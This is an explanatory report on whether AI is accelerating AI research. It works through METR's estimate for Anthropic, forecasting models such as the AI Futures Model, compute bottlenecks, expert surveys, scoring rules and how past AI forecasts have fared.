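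Cotra estimates the labour uplift needed to double the pace of overall progress. If algorithms and compute each used to contribute half of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's role, and squares it to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

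That is the uplift needed when the acceleration begins. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so labour has to keep growing more quickly to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift would have to be about 10, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day, for thinking and meetings as well as coding. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because they would have to coordinate with each other.

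### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside assessment of research acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

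METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, a restriction that some news coverage left out. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

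The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would make its recent gains look larger, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

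METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz points out that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks, and Cotra notes that it included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause.

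METR's range also covers very different situations inside the company. If algorithms used to contribute half of progress and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the square-root formula implies that an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one requires an initial labour uplift of only about 2. Twice the old pace requires an uplift of about 7, and three times the old pace requires about 18.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),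 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

AI could double the pace of AI research while still working with human researchers. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

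### One jump or a faster trend

Some of Anthropic's gain may be a one-off. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger class of model, scored almost 6 points above the old trend on the company's own index. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller, later model, scored only about 1 point above it. If the gain came only from building a bigger model, Anthropic's best score would jump once and then go back to rising at the old rate.

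dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways. One good match to the data was a jump with Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. The table shows why this is hard to distinguish from a doubling. It assumes an old rate of 15 points a year and a jump of 6 points.

| Reading | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year |
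|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 15 | 15 |
| One jump, then the old trend | 21 | 15 |
| One jump and a trend 1.63 times as steep | 30 | 24 |
| Trend twice as steep, with no jump | 30 | 30 |

The second row can't explain METR's data. Mowshowitz thinks it is a valid reading of the public models alone, but not when the unreleased models are included, whose scores kept rising quickly. dprkay agrees there was more than a jump, and suspects the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently. But two of the unreleased models seem to be different versions of public ones, so they add less independent evidence than it appears.

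A second rival explanation attributes much less to AI. Writing after METR's report, nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that speedup to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was simply benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

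This objection is harder to answer from public evidence. It is supported by OpenAI's results: its researchers also use agents heavily, yet its best score rose at close to its usual rate between December 2025 and September 2026. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, many months before its progress sped up, so the objection's explanation works only if Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning much later. METR may have seen evidence that rules out this explanation. Without such evidence, the acceleration is much better supported than the claim that AI caused 80% of it.

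If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its pace should level off at about double in 2027, as OpenAI's did. If its own models are causing the acceleration, its pace should keep rising that year as those models improve.

### Measuring the research itself

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000. It also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent achieves, so the ratio doesn't measure how much agents increase researchers' productivity.

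In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so agents can't explain the whole increase. In its November update, OpenAI lists agent use as an input to research, and lines of code, experiments and its own version of the ECI as outputs. Of these, only OpenAI's version of the ECI directly measures whether the models got better.

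OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. For example, if AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times as fast, and the other 20% takes up 71% of the time. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents wrote. Even so, the company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

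Anthropic's figures are similarly hard to convert into an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September, the company reported that Claude led about 26% of its research and development tasks, up from zero in February. People still supervised those tasks and gave high-level direction, according to Waldvogel (2026), in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*.

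None of these figures shows whether AI makes good research decisions. In preliminary results from a test by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, which includes choosing good experiments, but only on tasks with checkable results.

Better research choices could directly ease the shortage of compute by getting more from each chip. In the square-root formula, tripling labour multiplies output by 1.7, and doubling what researchers get from each chip as well multiplies it by about 2.4. But when Epoch AI gave models its own research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. Models may therefore be good at finding the next useful experiment but poor at deciding which problem is worth a year of work.

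### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* illustrates the feedback loop with a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI agents to write its code and then to do its research. By the end of 2027, the company has superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, also maintains a mathematical model of the loop, the AI Futures Model. Its inputs include growth in compute, the number of human researchers, how much coding work AI can do and how well it chooses experiments. The model runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs and records when each reaches certain milestones.

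| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

The August version estimated the first milestone in three ways, from time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift. It gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so a simple form of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and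 gives a date of May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the first two numbers. With a current uplift of 1.2 instead of 2, the date moves a year later. Anthropic's staff surveys imply an earlier date, with uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026, a doubling time of about two months. Extending that trend would put an Automated Coder in September 2026, but Claude was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development tasks then, so Kokotajlo was right to use a lower uplift and slower growth.

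METR's report then changed the project's forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. This is close to what METR's figures give, since 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how the causes combine. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches this pace five months later, in about April 2027. Three months earlier, in August, members of the same team had judged that events were moving only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The two results don't directly conflict, because the earlier comparison averaged several measures and the new one uses only the pace of progress.

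| | August 2026 | November 2026, after METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 because of AI | Under 4% even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive | Central estimate for Anthropic |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029 | All the authors think it likely to arrive in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | – | 35–65%, depending on the author |

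The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less acceleration, predicting only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace for 2026.

### How the extrapolations differ

Lifland and colleagues kept the old model but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimates. Among the remaining futures with an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They also tried several simpler methods.

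| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in choosing experiments at a constant pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend labour uplift exponentially, from staff reports | Mid-2028 |

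The first method gives July or September, depending on whether it accounts for uncertainty in its inputs. The third gives December if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within twelve months. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, so it can't be evidence that they will.

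The first two methods and the last one give dates of 2027 or 2028 without including any further speed-up from automation. These early dates therefore depend on how fast models are improving now and how much improvement a Superhuman AI Researcher needs, not on an intelligence explosion. Davidson makes the same distinction, treating METR's report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

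The agreement between the dates in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent gains are partly a one-off, several of the dates will be too early.

The February date is also doubtful because the model gave less than a 4% chance to what seems to have happened. The model may have been unlucky, but it may also have been wrong. Keeping only its most extreme futures corrects for bad luck but can make an error in the model worse, since those futures often reached 1.7 through assumptions that also imply very rapid progress later. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later. They looked for mistakes in the model that could explain the surprise, but reached no strong conclusion. July to December 2027 therefore seems a better summary of their evidence than February,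 though that range still relies on METR's estimate being about right.

### Bottlenecks and the case for slower change

The main reason to expect later dates is that labour may stop being the scarce input. The square-root formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Economists often use a more general formula:

output = (½ × labour<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½ × compute<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

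The parameter *ρ* (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. As it approaches zero, the formula becomes the square-root one. The more negative it is, the sooner compute becomes a bottleneck. The table shows how output changes when labour grows but compute doesn't.

| Compute as a bottleneck | 3 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*ρ* near 0) | 1.7 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
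| Moderate (*ρ* = −0.4) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Strong (*ρ* = −1) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With three times the labour, the rows are almost the same, so early data on uplift can't show which row is right. METR's estimate is more informative because, by Cotra's calculation, AI can double overall progress only if algorithms improve at least 2.5 times as fast, which is impossible in the bottom row. Davidson argues on similar grounds that the speed-up so far rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists expect. That argument holds only if AI caused most of the speed-up, which is the part of METR's findings that outsiders can't check.

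In the moderate case, which remains possible, an uplift of 11 to 22 is enough to double the pace of overall progress, but even unlimited labour can't make algorithms improve more than 5.7 times as fast. If algorithms previously contributed half of progress, overall progress would reach at most a little over three times its old pace. Davidson considers bottlenecks that appear later, like this one, the most plausible kind.

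Events at OpenAI suggest that compute is already scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities, and the computing allocated to experiments on Astra models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers moved other reinforcement learning work onto the chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The quick reuse of the chips suggests that researchers had more experiments in mind than they could run. Models that choose experiments well would ease this shortage, but they would also propose more experiments worth running.

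Money may limit labour as well. dprkay calculates that the heaviest users at OpenAI doubled their spending on tokens in about five weeks in the summer of 2026. The company could afford only a few more doublings even if the tokens cost it a tenth of the public price, though more efficient models would allow some further growth.

Diminishing returns could slow the loop even if shortages of compute and money don't. Each improvement in algorithms takes more work than the last, so labour uplift has to keep rising to maintain the same pace. Davidson has also argued that many improvements help only in very large training runs, so research could slow if those runs stopped growing. On the first concern, he replies that recent research has been slightly more productive than expected, since techniques such as reinforcement learning made progress easier for a while. On the second, he takes METR's failure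 to find a bottleneck as evidence against a slowdown. But METR looked only a year ahead, and training compute is unlikely to stop growing in that time.

Evidence about labour uplift is also weak, because much of it comes from asking staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey to argue that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR said that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the wording was problematic, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. In METR's own 2025 trial, developers didn't know whether AI was making them faster or slower.

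A reported uplift of 4 is hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests it could mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but could each do four hours of work in every hour. By that standard, Redwood Research thought an uplift of 4 was very unlikely in April 2026. By autumn, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the 10 implied by METR's estimate. The match is somewhat reassuring, but Cotra's figure could easily be half or twice as large, and it already assumes that AI caused the doubling.

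METR's main estimate avoids much of this problem because it uses benchmark scores, but those scores mostly reflect tasks with clear answers, on which models improve fastest. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to choose research directions and judge results that take months to arrive. If models keep improving slowly at that work, benchmark scores could keep rising at double the old pace while human work still limited the pace of research.

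Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is the best-known forecast of slower change. It isn't directly comparable with a 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because automating all work requires much more than automating AI research. The AI Futures Model's closest milestone to full automation is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which it gives a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 and still agree with Erdil's date, if they thought limited compute and slow real-world tests would delay the automation of other work.

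Davidson is between the two camps. He thinks the evidence on an intelligence explosion "still could go either way". Even if no explosion follows, he expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast after AI research is automated. If it became three times as fast, the twelve years from 2028 to 2040 would bring 36 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

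## Using expert judgement and scoring past forecasts

Nobody has measured how AI research goes once AI does most of it, so Davidson's and Erdil's forecasts rest partly on judgement. Researchers who want more than one person's judgement can survey many experts once, question a smaller panel repeatedly, recruit people with a record of accurate forecasts, or see what people bet on.

### Surveys, panels and markets

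The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. It invited about 20,000 of them to its 2023 survey, and 2,778 replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because of how the questions were framed. If sceptics are less likely to respond, the survey's forecast dates will be too early by an unknown amount.

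In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Part of the shift may come from asking different people, since the 2023 survey recruited researchers from six publication venues instead of two.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the researchers' median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved such a problem in autumn 2026.

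The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem of changing respondents with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also included 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments.

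The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest survey wave on AI capabilities, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered this question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these increases can't come from a change in who was asked.

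The choice of panelists still matters. One reader of the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, had them read memos arguing for those views, and then polled them. Such a poll can show what one community thinks but is weak evidence that the community is right.

AI Digest's yearly survey is open to anyone and covers only the near future. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the survey's latest topics as benchmark scores, company revenues, AI's effect on researchers' productivity and public opinion. In the 2025 round, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

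The fourth method is a prediction market. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions, including one taken from AI Digest's 2026 survey. If a share that pays 1 when an event happens costs 0.21, the price implies a 21% chance of the event. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 30% expects to profit by buying shares, and their buying pushes the price up.

### How wording moves the date

In the 2023 survey, the forecast for full automation of labour is 69 years later than the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task. Slow adoption doesn't explain this gap, because the survey asked when every occupation would become *automatable*. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better should also be able to do every occupation. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect how people think about "tasks" and "occupations" rather than what they believe about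 AI. Sarma and colleagues add that different framings of the same milestone can move the median forecast by 10 to 15 years.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050.

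Experts give AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving. If it does arrive, they put the chance that it comes before 2050 at one-half, and before 2065 at three-quarters. The overall probability is therefore only about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s.

The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, is at the other extreme. The last of its nine predictions in October 2026 was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI. In a year's time, a supporter could cite the mathematical results to argue that it had come true, and a critic could cite failed freelance projects to argue that it hadn't, without either of them misreading it.

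| Who answered | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation is automatable | 2116 |
| LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI, as defined above, exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |

The dates in the table would differ even if everyone agreed about AI. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions when they look at the same data and use the same definition.

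Wording can also distort how researchers report the answers. In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw* (2025) objected that the two are different. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving zero probability to a majority choosing "rapid". According to comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, it then corrected both the post and the report.

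### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecasting question can be settled if two people who disagree about AI would still agree on the answer once the date arrives. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a good example because most of its text covers what could go wrong.

The answer is the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. Traders bet on eight ranges, and a score of exactly 165.0 belongs to 165–170. If Epoch AI changes its method, the latest official scores count. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the judge named in the rules, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. The judge may also include a model released in 2026 but tested later.

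The clause about methods turned out to be necessary, since Epoch AI changed its method in November. Another clause, which excludes systems that cost more to run than people would cost for the same work, is less practical because it requires estimating the human cost of each question. Nobody is likely to do that for dozens of benchmarks, so the judge will probably take the number from Epoch AI's website.

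LEAP instead lets a majority of its own panel decide the outcome of its AGI question. This guarantees an answer even for a vague concept, but panelists then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

Some of the most useful questions are harder to settle. Sarma and colleagues want more questions to be conditional, because a government needs to know how its choices would change the outcome. "If Congress limits training compute, what will the highest index score be in 2028?" is more useful to a legislator than the Manifold question. But researchers can score that forecast only if Congress passes the limit, and even then they can't observe what would have happened without it.

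### Scoring the Manifold forecast

Two rules are in common use, and on both a lower score is better. The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the possible outcomes:

Brier score = Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *o*<sub>*i*</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability given to outcome *i*, and *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others. The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to what happened:

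log score = −ln(*p*<sub>outcome</sub>)

In March 2026, the Manifold market put 29% on the range 170–175. If the final score falls there, the error for that range is 0.29 − 1 = −0.71, and its square is 0.50. The squared errors for the other seven ranges add up to 0.10, so the Brier score is 0.61. The log score is −ln(0.29) ≈ 1.24. The table shows both scores for every possible outcome.

| Highest ECI score of 2026 | March price | Brier score | Log score |
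|---|---|---|---|
| Below 155 | 1.8% | 1.15 | 4.02 |
| 155–160 | 4% | 1.11 | 3.22 |
| 160–165 | 11% | 0.97 | 2.21 |
| 165–170 | 21% | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| 170–175 | 29% | 0.61 | 1.24 |
| 175–180 | 19% | 0.81 | 1.66 |
| 180–185 | 7% | 1.05 | 2.66 |
| 185 or more | 7% | 1.05 | 2.66 |

Someone who knew nothing and gave each range a probability of one-eighth would get a Brier score of 0.88 and a log score of 2.08 whatever happened. The market therefore gets a better score than this if the answer is between 165 and 180, and a worse one otherwise.

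GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, so the first three rows are very unlikely unless Epoch AI revises its scores downwards. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 at the start of 2027, on the border between the two most likely ranges. The market would get a Brier score of 0.77 if the final score were 169.9 and 0.61 if it were 170.0, although its forecast would be equally good in both cases.

Neither the Brier score nor the log score depends on how close a forecast's misplaced probability is to the correct range. Suppose two forecasters each put 20% on the correct range, but the first puts the remaining 80% on the range next to it and the second puts it three ranges away. Both get a Brier score of 1.28 and a log score of 1.61. The ranked probability score accounts for distance by comparing the forecast's cumulative probability with the outcome's at each boundary between ranges and adding up the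 squared differences. The first forecaster is off by 0.8 at one boundary and scores 0.64, while the second is off by 0.8 at three boundaries and scores 1.92.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier and log scores by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. On both scores, lower is better. Someone who believes a yes-or-no event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.42 if they report 70%, and 0.60 if they report 100%. The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens, having given it a probability of 0.1% instead of 1.8% barely changes the Brier score but raises the log score from 4.0 to 6.9. Having given it 0% makes the log score infinite. The log score is probably the better choice for rare, serious events, because it distinguishes a forecaster who thought a disaster unlikely from one who ruled it out.

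Judging a forecaster's skill takes many questions, preferably about unrelated things. On a single question, a forecaster who put 29% on the right range could have been skilled or lucky. Ten questions about ten benchmarks may provide little more evidence than one if a single advance, such as reasoning models, moves all ten scores together.

### Forecasts that were too slow

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but recent growth looked faster, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, though it was uncertain. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. By 5 March, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would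 still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours.

That correction may have gone too far. According to the second-hand account of METR's November results, the best models could do tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. This is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below the March guess. The January median was probably too low, but METR used new tasks in November, so the question as written may never have a clear answer.

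The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides a longer record. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

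Superforecasters and experts both did badly on mathematics. Superforecasters had given AI's 2025 gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Their Brier scores, 1.91 and 1.67, make the forecasts look almost equally bad. Their log scores, 3.8 and 2.5, differ more because the experts had given the medal almost four times the probability.

Forecasters made the same mistake later, when reasoning models were already in use. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, a panelist who considered himself more optimistic than most, gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. The table lists other forecasts for the end of 2026 and what happened before then.

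| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

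The horizon forecast is the most puzzling, because forecasters could have extrapolated an existing trend. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. At METR's doubling time of about 131 days, it would have reached almost six hours by the end of December. Todd forecast six hours, while the median expert and the median superforecaster expected little more than half that.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, even though a steady trend on a logarithmic scale would next take the score to 8%. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

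### Forecasts that were too fast

The errors for 2025 were more mixed. Cotra's forecasts for that year were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too low on revenue. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual top score was 81%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

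That review also shows that a score can depend on which version of a forecast someone grades. The time-horizon curve originally published with *AI 2027* contained an error. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, so readers who had seen only the published chart were right to call it too fast. But the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version from the underlying model.

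Famous forecasts have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and counted one as correct, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025;
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
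- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Todd is less critical of the heads of AI companies. He finds that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong treats one that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. *2025 in AI predictions*, for example, lists a prediction that a model as good as o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. It marks the prediction "false, but close" because a suitable model arrived in the fourth quarter.

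The State of AI Report has graded its own predictions since 2018. Of 69, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its predictions for the year to October 2026 did worse than usual, with two hits, five partly right and three misses. The overall success rate of 48% is better than it would be for coin tosses, because the report tends to predict unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Predicting every year that nothing unusual will happen would give a higher rate but tell readers much less.

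### What selection does to these lists

A list of widely publicized predictions will include many that overestimated the pace of AI progress, because a claim that AI will change little next year doesn't make headlines. Forecasters' reviews of their own predictions lean toward underestimates if people are more likely to write about a surprise than about a year that went as expected.

Reviewing forecasts before their target date can also make them look too low overall. Todd wrote in October 2026 about forecasts for the end of that year. By October, a forecast could already have proved too low, but one that looked too high still had two months to come true. Suppose that 10 of 20 such forecasts will turn out too low and 10 too high. If results have already passed six of the low ones by October, a review that month will find six forecasts that were too low and none that were too high.

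This problem is worse for long-range forecasts. Musk's forecast failed on a known date, but a forecast that AI will solve no Millennium Prize problem before 2054 can be proved wrong in any year before then and can't be proved right until 2054. For decades, the only forecasts of this kind that can be settled will be those that underestimated how fast AI would progress.

These effects don't account for all of the error. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, and scores passed that or came within a few points of it more than three years early. No method of choosing examples could produce an error that large. There is good evidence that most forecasters underrated progress on checkable tasks in 2026, but much weaker evidence that they always do, since they were about right on benchmarks in 2025. Todd and most others also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by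 now.

Accuracy on short-range forecasts may also be a poor guide to accuracy on longer ones. Epoch AI found that people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it late scored about the same on AI Digest's 2025 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to use tournament questions that run until 2030 to test whether people who are accurate over a few years are also accurate over longer periods. For now, there is little evidence that doing well on questions about 2026 makes someone's forecast about 2040 more trustworthy.

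### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. *ForecastBench* (2024) tests models on questions about future events, so the answers can't be in their training data. In its first round of 1,000 questions, the best language models did only about as well as the general public.

By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It also ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which need more judgement about one-off events than questions about economic data or share prices.

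The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, however, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, calls this a comparison with a "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. The company has an interest in the result, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

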